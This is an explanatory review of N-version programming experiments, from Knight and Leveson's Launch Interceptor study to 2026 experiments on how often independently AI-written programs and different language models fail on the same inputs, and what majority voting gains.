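Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. One such fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees, which puts the other two on the same side of the first, or 180 degrees, which puts the first between them. More than one programmer left out the 180-degree case. Because the rest of their algorithms differed, the omission made one version fail 231 times and another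 only 37 times, but both versions failed on all 37 of those inputs. The programmers made this mistake because they had not thought through the geometry, not because the specification was at fault.

Programs containing the same mistake sometimes failed on different inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs.

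In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to faults and found that apparently different mistakes also caused failures on the same inputs. Some of these mistakes were in quite unrelated parts of the programs. They suggest that certain special inputs cause difficulty in several parts of a solution at once. For example, points that lie almost in a line could cause errors in one program's calculation of an angle and another's calculation of a circle. This is the mechanism behind Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function, and it means that checking versions for identical faults will miss much of what they have in common.

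The Launch Interceptor problem may exaggerate how often independently written programs fail together. Many of its conditions hold if any suitable group of points satisfies them, so they can mask errors as the conditions in the earlier alarm example did. Bishop estimates that this masking alone could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently, and suggests that the problem is something of a "worst case". The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of how frequent joint failures will be in other software, though it is strong evidence against assuming independence.

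Every shared fault appeared in versions from both universities, which were some 3,000 miles apart. The programmers had no common notes or code beyond what the experimenters gave them. Partitioning a lesson store removes one way for many agents to come to make the same mistake, but these versions failed together without a shared store. Brilliant and colleagues also doubted that minor changes to the working environment would help much.

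### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the two inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment in a series of papers. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Some of the objections concerned the 27 programmers, 21 of whom had worked as programmers for less than a year outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had used students too, and that one participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made errors whose failures coincided with those of a student who had none. A single case proves little, and the Project on Diverse Software, which Bishop describes, is more informative. Experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of a reactor protection program.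 Comparison of the three versions uncovered seven faults that came from gaps and ambiguities in the specification, two of which appeared in two versions, but no mistakes in design or coding. Better programmers may well make fewer mistakes of the kind Knight and Leveson found, but they still depend on the specification they share.

Avizienis also conjectured that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. His team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had written six versions of a flight-control program in six languages and found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that failures on the same input affect a voter whether or not the faults are identical, and that the UCLA team had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the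 algorithms, which left the versions little room to differ. Their reply is convincing on the question of independence.

Later work partly supports Avizienis on the quality of the programs. The teams in a flight-control experiment that Lyu and He published in 1993 followed a stricter process. According to Bishop, their programs had about 0.05 faults per thousand lines of code left after two rounds of acceptance testing, compared with 3 for the Launch Interceptor programs. The benefit of voting changed much less. After the first round of testing, a vote among three versions failed on average about 13 times less often than one version, which is no better than the 19-fold average improvement in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The vote failed 58 times less often than one version if the voting system also corrected errors inside the versions as they ran.

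Another complaint was that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but said the tests only screened programs for the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. A version that fails on 1 input in 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of passing 200 tests, so more testing would surely have found more faults, but it is less clear that the remaining failures would have been more independent. If programmers overlook a special case, their colleagues are likely to overlook it too when they write the tests. In the UCLA experiment, two of the 82 faults that the team removed before acceptance were identical, and so were two of the 11 found afterwards. These numbers are too small to settle whether testing removes shared faults first, but they don't support that idea.

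The critics also objected to the definition of failure. A vote counted as a failure if most of the versions were wrong, even if they were wrong in different ways and the voter could have detected the disagreement. Knight and Leveson recounted the votes separately for each of the 241 values and got the same results. The remaining complaint, that the programs were small, also applies to the UCLA programs.

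Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures for the one problem they studied, and advised against N-version programming in crucial systems whose safety case depends on that assumption. Much of the quarrel was over the claim that voting is useless, which they had not made.

### The same avionics program, 17 years apart

In 1985 NASA sponsored a second large experiment, in which 20 teams of two graduate students at four universities each wrote a version of the same aircraft navigation program. The program estimates acceleration from eight sensors and has to work out which of them have failed. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) give the main analysis in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Their group included John Kelly, one of the critics of the Launch Interceptor experiment. According to Knight and Leveson,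 the group also concluded that the versions did not fail independently.

The developers sent in more than 200 questions about the specification, and NASA's report *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reprints them. Testing before the main trial found 61 distinct faults. Only seven of these were similar across versions, though some appeared in as many as 14 of the 20, according to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*. Most of the seven were trivial and easy to catch, but the two difficult ones both came from ambiguous passages in the specification.

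The finished versions went through 920,746 test runs. *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) reports how many versions failed on each run. The average failure rate, calculated from those counts, was 0.0053. Two versions, one from UCLA and one from the University of Illinois, accounted for at least 97 percent of all failures. They failed together on at least 20,000 runs, about eight times as many as expected if their failures were independent.

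Both of these versions left a result unset after declaring that the whole sensor system had failed, but this shared mistake never affected both on the same input. Most of their joint failures occurred when the Illinois version's form of the mistake coincided with an unrelated mistake in the UCLA version, which gave a variable the wrong starting value. Walker and Caglayan list 17 pairs of versions that failed together although their programmers had made no similar mistake. They also compared versions by university and found that using different sites did little to prevent similar errors.

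In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the same program, this time in C and from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk later ran the versions on 100,000 random inputs, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Thirty versions never failed, and the other four failed 4,731 times in total, an average failure rate of 0.0014 across all 34. Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, and no input made three fail. All 57 joint failures involved version 34, a poorly written program in which the team had hard-coded some intermediate results to fit a particular test case.

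Cai and colleagues present this as strong support for N-version programming, but two of their comparisons need correcting. They put the NASA failure rate at 0.069 per version, which would make the Hong Kong versions 50 times better. Walker and Caglayan's counts give a NASA rate of 0.0053, which makes the Hong Kong versions only about four times better. Cai and colleagues also calculate that a three-version vote was about 15,000 times more reliable than one version, by dividing the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three. But each failing pair belongs to 32 of those groups, so the gain is nearer 460. Their more cautious estimate of 900 to 20,000 also assumes that a vote among three fails one-eleventh as often as a pair fails together. On these data it fails three times as often, because any of the three pairs can outvote the remaining version. Correcting this lowers the estimate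 to roughly 30 to 650.

The table compares the three experiments. Its gains are averages over all possible groups of three versions and follow from the published failure counts.

| | Launch Interceptor | NASA | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Test inputs | 1,000,000 | 920,746 | 100,000 |
| Average failure rate of one version | 0.0007 | 0.0053 | 0.0014 |
| Gain from a two-out-of-three vote | 19 times | 13 times | 460 times |
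| Gain if failures were independent | 640 times | about 115 times | 410 times |

The Hong Kong versions are the only ones that did as well as independence predicts. Multiplying their failure rates gives about 63 joint failures, close to the 57 that occurred. But some pairs differed widely from the prediction. Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as predicted, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together, though independence predicts 17 joint failures. Only four versions ever failed, so the experiment provides little evidence about dependence in general. The vote did so well mainly because 97 percent of the possible groups contained at most one faulty version.

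The teams' faults overlapped more during development than in the final tests. Five kinds of fault turned up during testing in both experiments, although the experiments differed in country, decade and programming language. Eleven of the NASA teams and four of the Hong Kong teams failed to cut each sensor reading down to its lowest 12 bits, as required. The most common fault in Hong Kong, found in 13 of the 34 versions, was in the display routine, one of the easiest parts of the program. Cai and colleagues suspect that the teams paid it too little attention. Inputs can therefore be "hard" in Eckhardt and Lee's sense because everyone thinks the part of the program that handles them is easy. Acceptance testing removed these faults, which is why the finished versions had so few in common.

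### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Voting can be worth the money even when the versions do not fail independently. A developer who can afford three ordinary versions could instead spend the whole budget on one excellent version. *N-version design versus one good version* (Hatton, 1997) argued for the three, especially where failure is costly. Going by the Launch Interceptor average, the excellent version would have to be 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one to match three ordinary versions with voting, even though the ordinary versions' failures are strongly correlated.

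Hatton's argument holds only if the gain from voting stays the same or grows as the versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by discarding the least reliable Launch Interceptor versions one at a time, as a rough stand-in for a better development process. The gain fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose to 47 after nine, which broadly favours Hatton. The NASA data show the opposite trend. In that experiment, the failure rate depended on how many sensors had failed before and during a run. The gain was only a factor of two in the condition where versions were most reliable, failing about 4 times in 100,000, but a factor of 64 in a condition where they failed 6 times in 1,000. Neither experiment was designed to test this, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot tell in advance which trend will apply.

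Results also varied widely around the averages. Bishop reports that in the NASA experiment, 60 to 80 percent of groups masked every failure, depending on the operating condition, while about a tenth of groups cut the failure rate by 20 percent or less.

The other condition is that extra effort on a single program brings limited returns. In 2001, Lui Sha compared the two ways of spending a fixed budget and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hatton. Pike (2009) summarises Sha's conclusion in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* as being that one carefully made version is almost always better, even if the faults in the three are uncorrelated. The disagreement depends largely on how fast a program improves with work. If three times the effort makes a single program 20 times as reliable, it is more reliable than the average Launch Interceptor vote. If its developers soon stop finding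 the faults that remain, the three ordinary versions are a better use of the budget.

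## Experiments with programs written independently by AI

Coding agents can write dozens of versions of a program at little cost, but those versions may fail on the same inputs.

### The Launch Interceptor program, written by agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents instead of students. They used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models, and asked each model for one version in each of three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), 69 in all. Every agent received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples and a ready-made function for comparing decimal numbers, but no hint about which algorithms to use. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output during the acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Ron and colleagues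 ran the other 48 on the same million inputs and counted failures as Knight and Leveson had.

Twenty-seven of the 48 versions written by agents never failed, compared with six of the 27 written by students in the 1986 experiment. The agents' versions failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, compared with about 700 for the students' versions. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with people also had much lower failure rates than the 1986 one, so the difference may be due more to the students' high failure rates than to the agents' skill.

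The versions failed together more often than independence predicts, with two or more failing on 429 inputs against a predicted 115. This excess is smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986, but one very poor version distorts it by raising the prediction. That version failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and is involved in about 85 of the 115 predicted coincidences. The published counts imply, however, that an average pair of agent-written versions failed together about 550 times as often as independence predicts, compared with 36 times for the students' versions.

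#### One mistake in 18 versions

Nearly all of this overlap comes from one mistake in geometry. Two of the program's 15 conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program should find the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three. The two circles differ only when the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees. The smallest enclosing circle then has the longest side as its diameter, and the circle through the points is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through them has a radius of 2.5. If the permitted radius is 2.2, a version with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

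The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those versions failed on no others. Eight of the 18 were in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python, and they came from more than one vendor's agents. The language made little difference because the same wrong idea about circles can be written in any of them. It is less clear why models from different vendors had the same wrong idea. They all worked from one specification, and Ron and colleagues also list overlapping training data and related model lineages as possible common causes. The experiment can't separate these. Another plausible contributing reason is that the formula for a circle through three points is standard and solves a problem very close to the one set.

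Ron and colleagues trace most of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle conditions are difficult but unambiguous. Two conditions about angles are ambiguous because a program can measure either the angle inside a corner or the one outside it. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with the rounding tolerance that the specification prescribes, versions from one Gemini model disagreed with the reference program in borderline cases. A clearer specification would help with the angles but might not have prevented the mistake about circles.

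#### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three versions under a majority vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for one version to 131 for a group of three, and 68 percent of the groups never failed. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures about 1,250-fold instead of threefold. Much of the threefold reduction comes from outvoting the worst version. Without that version, the mean would fall only from 173 to 123.

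Of the 5,452 groups that still failed on at least one input, all but 46 did so because at least two of their three versions had the circle fault. In these groups, 31 percent of the total, the vote was wrong on all 419 inputs, so the 95th percentile and the maximum number of failures per group are both 419. The other 46 groups each failed on about ten inputs.

Larger groups help here because only 18 of the 48 versions had the fault, but the improvement is gradual. In 27 percent of five-version groups, a majority would still have the circle fault. A vote among all 48 versions would have been right on every input. If more than half of the versions had had the fault, larger groups would have been wrong more often, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

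One harness, OpenAI Codex running GPT-5 models, did better than most of the mixed groups. All 11 of its admitted versions got through the million inputs without a failure. An operator could have used any one of them without a vote, but would have needed something like the million-input trial to know that, because a version with the circle fault has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests.

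Each combination of harness, model and language produced only one program, so the experiment cannot show whether the same agent would repeat its mistake on a second attempt, or how much of the difference between vendors is due to chance. It also used only one specification, whose many yes-or-no conditions may have made joint failures unusually common in both this experiment and the 1986 one.

### 224 contest problems

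In July 2026 Nogueira and colleagues, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reported on a much larger range of tasks. They started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed those that were too easy, too hard or too short, along with a few that had more than one right answer, which left 224. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three prompting strategies: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. With five attempts at every combination, each problem had up to 900 programs.

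The researchers discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed any of three basic tests, as an acceptance test would. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input allowed. On ordinary tests, 66 percent of the pairs they compared failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, 72 percent did, and the average excess of joint failures rose from 2.0 to 3.4 standard deviations. Redundancy is therefore less useful on unusual inputs, where an operator may most want a second opinion.

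#### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

To find out how much this correlation costs, Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness. Let S be the average reliability of the programs in a group when each works alone, V the reliability of their majority vote, and I the reliability the vote would have if they failed independently. Then

redundancy effectiveness = (V − S) / (I − S).

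A program or a vote counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. The researchers add up the gains across all groups before dividing, so groups with little to gain do not distort the result.

Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests. None of them solves the problem alone, so S is 0. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would pass any given test with probability 0.972 and all ten tests with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. Voting solves the problem if the three programs fail different tests, but not if they all fail the same one. Over many groups like this one, an effectiveness of 0.44 would mean that voting solves about a third of the problems instead of three-quarters.

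| What the programs in a group have in common | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions | Reliability of the vote, five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Same prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| At least two different models | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

A single program had an average reliability of 0.88. Voting among five programs raised this to 0.91, but it would have reached about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. Using five programs instead of three added almost nothing to effectiveness. Nearly a third of the programs that passed the basic tests failed at least one later test, so the reliability figures may leave out edge cases, which would make voting look somewhat better than it is.

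#### Why the least diverse groups were the most reliable

Groups of five programs from one model gained the least from voting, yet their reliability was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to the basic tests, which strong models passed more often, so those models supplied a disproportionate share of the same-model groups. For a vote to reach 0.94 with an effectiveness of only 0.24, the individual programs must have averaged at least about 0.92, which is higher than the mixed groups' reliability after voting.

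For each of the twelve models, a group of three gained more from voting when it included other models than when it did not, so the comparison does not show that using one model makes a vote more reliable. But the quality of the model can matter more than the diversity of the group. No combination of models beat GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which had a reliability of 0.98 by itself. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

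An operator who can identify the best model for a task should therefore start with it, and add others only if tests show that they correct its mistakes. The case for diversity is stronger when nobody knows which model is best, or when the operator wants to use disagreement between models as a warning. Results also depend heavily on which models are combined. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any two models, and groups of five drawn from them had an effectiveness of 0.69. Groups drawn from two weaker models, Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, did slightly worse than their members alone.

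#### Different failures from the same fault

Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, which asked whether equal values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Yet most had made the same mistake of judging from totals, such as the size of the grid, without looking at where the values lay. Voting among programs like these helps as long as they fail on different inputs, but that protection depends on the mix of inputs and could disappear if the work changed.

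Other faults occurred mostly in programs written by particular models. On one problem, many programs used a method that was too slow. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models wrote none. Replacing one of these four models with one of the strongest would remove the fault from the resulting program, but changing the original model's prompt probably would not.

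Contest problems are short and have one correct answer, so these results may not carry over to large systems. Nogueira and colleagues regard such problems as a best case for independence, because production software adds unclear requirements and shared dependencies. The twelve models tested did not include the largest ones then available. Stronger models tended to fail in more distinctive ways, so newer models may combine better. However, different programs written by the same strong model still failed on much the same inputs.

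### Model, language, prompt and randomness

With five versions, the table shows that mixing models raised effectiveness the most, from 0.24 to 0.44. Mixing languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompting strategies only from 0.42 to 0.44. Even explicitly asking for an unconventional solution made little difference. *Coding Triangle* (2025) likewise reports that combining models reduces shared biases in the code they produce.

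The Launch Interceptor results are compatible with a small benefit from using different languages. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs in 63 percent of same-language pairs and 55 percent of different-language pairs. The figures were 65 percent for pairs from the same harness and 55 percent for pairs from different harnesses. These percentages depend heavily on the 18 versions with the circle fault.

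Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, reach a more favourable conclusion about using different programming languages. They used only three contest problems, but had 14 models write thousands of programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal. They compared these with programs that people had submitted to a contest website before AI assistants were common. They studied pairs of programs in which the system fails only if both programs fail, and measured the benefit by dividing the average failure probability of one program by that of a pair.

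On one problem, pairing an AI-written C++ program with a Java one made failures about 44,000 times rarer, compared with about 4,800 times for pairs drawn from all the AI programs. If the programs had failed independently, pairing would have made failures 20,000 times rarer. But these ratios come from pools in which the average program failed on only 1 input in 20,000, because the researchers had removed the less reliable programs. Nearly all the programs left were perfect. If 1 program in 1,000 is faulty, pairing makes failures 1,000 times rarer even when all the faulty programs fail on the same inputs. Almeida and colleagues warn that one remaining type of fault can inflate the figures when the pool is this reliable.

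The filter also removes the largest shared mistake. In this problem, a program receives two numbers and has to examine every number between them. People's programs failed about 43 percent of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs. That is exactly the number of inputs in which the first number is larger than the second, so many programmers had probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs from open-weight models also failed often on these inputs, while programs from commercial models failed on them only about 2.5 percent of the time. Choosing a different model helped here, but there is no obvious reason why choosing a different programming language would help.

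Language diversity should help most with faults that depend on the language, such as numbers too large for their type or limits on memory. That would fit the smaller effect in Nogueira and colleagues' broader set of problems, and the fact that using three languages did not stop programs from sharing the circle fault.

#### More randomness, or a human partner

Almeida and colleagues also varied temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each word. Higher temperatures made the programs more diverse. On two of the problems, pairing programs generated at the highest temperature cut failures by factors of 3.5 and 4.7. Higher temperatures also produced fewer usable programs. On one problem, the number fell from 3,723 to 1,964 as the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.5. On the third problem, the factor stayed near 1.15 at every temperature, because AI programs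 failed often on almost every test. The researchers suspect that the models had missed a requirement, such as the exact output format, and random variation in wording does little to correct an error that nearly every program shares.

Pairing an AI program with a human one worked much better on that third problem, with a reduction factor of about 8. The factors on the other two problems were about 15 and 2.3, so human programs were better partners than high-temperature AI programs on two of the three problems. In some of the filtered pools, the mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is rare evidence of the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller thought possible. But the human programs are old, and people who now write code with AI assistance may make mistakes more like the AI's.

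#### Code that only looks different

Differences in programs' code do not reliably predict differences in how they fail. Nogueira and colleagues found that prompting strategies hardly changed the structure of the code, while different models produced visibly different programs that still failed on the same tests. In *PatchyBFT*, Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026) have nevertheless begun to use several models to diversify working software, specifically the protocols that keep copies of a service on different computers in agreement. These protocols tolerate only a limited number of faulty copies, so they can no longer guarantee agreement if every copy has the same bug.

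PatchyBFT uses models to rewrite individual functions of an existing program, then checks that the result still works and that the compiled code differs. It can replace up to 65 percent of a protocol's code. In a small trial, models given no hint about three known bugs removed all three while rewriting the affected functions. This is an advantage over methods that only rearrange a program. But Vogel and colleagues leave open whether different models write code that fails independently, and their checks do not measure this. Any fault in code that the models don't rewrite also remains in every copy.

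### When the majority is wrong

Voting is only one way to use several programs. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten small open models from five families write and repair programs. In their most favourable comparison, the models together solved 83 percent more problems than the best one alone. This counted a problem as solved if any model produced a program that passed the tests, but picking out that program was difficult.

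One method favoured programs that most resembled the others and often chose mistakes that several models shared, which Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call a "popularity trap". A method that deliberately chose dissimilar programs achieved up to 95 percent of the possible gain. It worked even with two models, but it produces a shortlist from which something else must pick the correct program. An operator with a reliable automatic test can therefore benefit when only one agent is correct, whereas a majority vote would discard that agent's program.

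### Agents that start from the same information

The agents studied by Ron and colleagues and by Nogueira and colleagues shared a specification and perhaps some training data, but they had no lesson store, and none had read conclusions drawn from another agent's work. Two other experiments come closer to agents sharing lessons, because they varied what the agents had seen.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, examined tests instead of redundant versions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services and wrote tests for them. The researchers planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services. The builder's own tests caught 85 percent of the faults, while tests written by a second copy of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, caught 95 percent. When the builder's tests missed a fault, the builder had typically handled some subtle interaction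 correctly but had not tested it. A fresh copy of the model can therefore improve testing even without a change of model family.

A verifier from another developer, GPT-5.5, caught only 85 percent. The experiment compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been less suited to the task, so this does not show that diversity of models is useless. GPT-5.5 also used a little over half as many tokens, the units of text that models process, as the fresh copy. The fresh copy's extra effort could also explain some of its advantage over the builder. GPT-5.5 did raise fewer false alarms. A defect in Sion and April's harness had made 282 tests fail on every program, whichever model had written the tests. After they corrected for it, GPT-5.5's tests would have blocked none of 15 correct programs, while the fresh copy's tests would have blocked eight.

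*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes the closest parallel to a shared wrong lesson. Rovai had built software that compares two public catalogues of satellites and other objects in space, and counts the objects that one catalogue lists as still in orbit and the other as gone. As a safeguard, the software computed the count twice, using different programming languages and data structures. Both methods gave 932, but the correct figure was about 220.

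Both calculations used the same list of status codes to identify objects that were no longer in orbit, and they treated objects with any other code as still in orbit. One such code records that a spacecraft has docked with another. One catalogue's record for Gemini 8, a crewed mission, ends when it docks, while the other catalogue records its landing. The software counted this as a disagreement, although both entries were correct and described different moments of the same flight.

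Rovai then showed the faulty calculation to three Claude models and asked each to write a second one. Some requests called for an "independent" calculation, and some forbade any sharing of code. Of 75 attempts, 72 again produced 932. Even when sharing code was forbidden, 27 of 30 attempts produced 932. When the models were given the catalogue's own definitions of the codes, 29 of 30 programs still returned that number. One program had comments correctly explaining that an exploded object continues as debris and that an object may survive a collision, but it made the same faulty comparison as the original.

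The existing code gave every later program the same mistaken premise, as a wrong lesson in a store might. The experiment used one task and one model family, and the models could not look anything up, so it does not show whether a model from another developer would have questioned the premise. Only one of the 75 programs would have exposed the mistake, because it stopped when it met an unclassified status code and listed the codes that needed a decision.

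## Comparisons of the errors different language models make

An operator who buys models from several developers is counting on them to make different mistakes. Rovai's experiment could not test whether they do, because it used only one developer's models. Several research groups have tested this by giving many models the same questions and recording which mistakes the models share.

### The same wrong answers

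Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. This avoids treating models as alike merely because both are accurate.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
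| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Increase if both models have the same developer | 2 points | 7 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 14 points | 5 points |

The last two rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature with the others held fixed. In the Hugging Face data, a shared base architecture added a further 8 points. Choosing models from different developers therefore reduces the overlap, but an operator who picks each developer's most accurate model may lose most or all of that benefit. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. The more capable a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of similarly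 capable models from other developers.

Models sold under different brand names can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Some agreement on multiple-choice tests may come from a preference for certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied 24 models and found that this preference was the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern stayed with the letters. But it depended on one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain most of the agreement on the leaderboards.

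### Algorithmic monoculture

The monoculture that Cohen and colleagues studied takes its name from farming, where one disease can wipe out fields planted with a single crop variety. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed algorithmic monoculture formally in 2021. They were concerned that even an accurate algorithm can do harm if many institutions use it.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Up to 20 employers ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. With 20 employers, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview if all the employers used one model, compared with only 0.3 percent if each ranked applicants independently at random. With a mix of models, about 20 percent got none. Mixing models thus prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but left far more applicants without interviews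 than random rankings would. Some of the exclusion that remained may be justified, since some applicants suit the job badly.

Monoculture can help some applicants. In a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the top-ranked applicants had many offers to choose from. Employers hired the best people when they used the latest model from each developer. Those models were more alike than a random mix, but their accuracy outweighed this drawback.

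A customer who gets a mistaken refusal from one agent in a fleet and tries another is in a similar position to these applicants. The customer has a better chance the second time if the agents use different models, but not as good a chance as you would expect from the number of models.

### Models released in 2026

Newer models also share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time on 400 pairs of responses, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges were both wrong 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Each judge was wrong about 8 percent of the time, so when one of the two was wrong, the other was also wrong about 60 percent of the time.

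Among six leading models, errors were about as correlated between developers (0.42 on average) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the accuracy of the vote rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, below the 93.3 percent that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved by themselves. The extra independence helped little because the small models made so many mistakes.

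These figures are based on few errors, about 32 per judge for the three most accurate models. A few faulty reference answers could explain part of the overlap, since accurate judges would all disagree with them.

Two other 2026 studies also found correlated errors across model families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* had 15 small models estimate unknown quantities. Errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* tested models on the narrow statistical task of predicting how strongly each of several variables affects an outcome. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and a Gemini 3 model had a correlation of 0.96, partly because both models mixed up a variable's overall association with the outcome and its effect when the other variables stay fixed.

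An operator may be able to find pairs of models that share fewer errors by comparing what the models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including GPT-5.6. They measured how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's, after allowing for how often each character occurred. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the pairs whose texts had least in common by this measure showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the texts did not predict this agreement. The relationship between the compression measure and agreement on wrong answers was modest, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes a group more reliable.

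### Forecasts and the people who read them

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made when forecasting real events. Each model estimated the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. An error was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

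The questions had closed between 2019 and 2025, so some answers might have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident. Excluding these questions changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78, so leaked answers probably do not explain the result, although this filter would miss answers that only one or two models had learned.

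A more serious problem is that both errors subtract the same outcome, which creates a correlation even between unrelated forecasts. Suppose that half the questions resolve as yes and that two programs pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Random guessing would therefore produce nearly the same figure as Spiro's models. Spiro does not calculate the right comparison, which depends on how accurate the models are and how widely their forecasts vary. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

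Spiro also tested whether the models had passed their errors on to people, and found no statistically significant influence after allowing for the fact that people and models were both moving towards the truth. Without that adjustment, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the result is weak evidence against a small influence. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, because their own forecasts were much more accurate.

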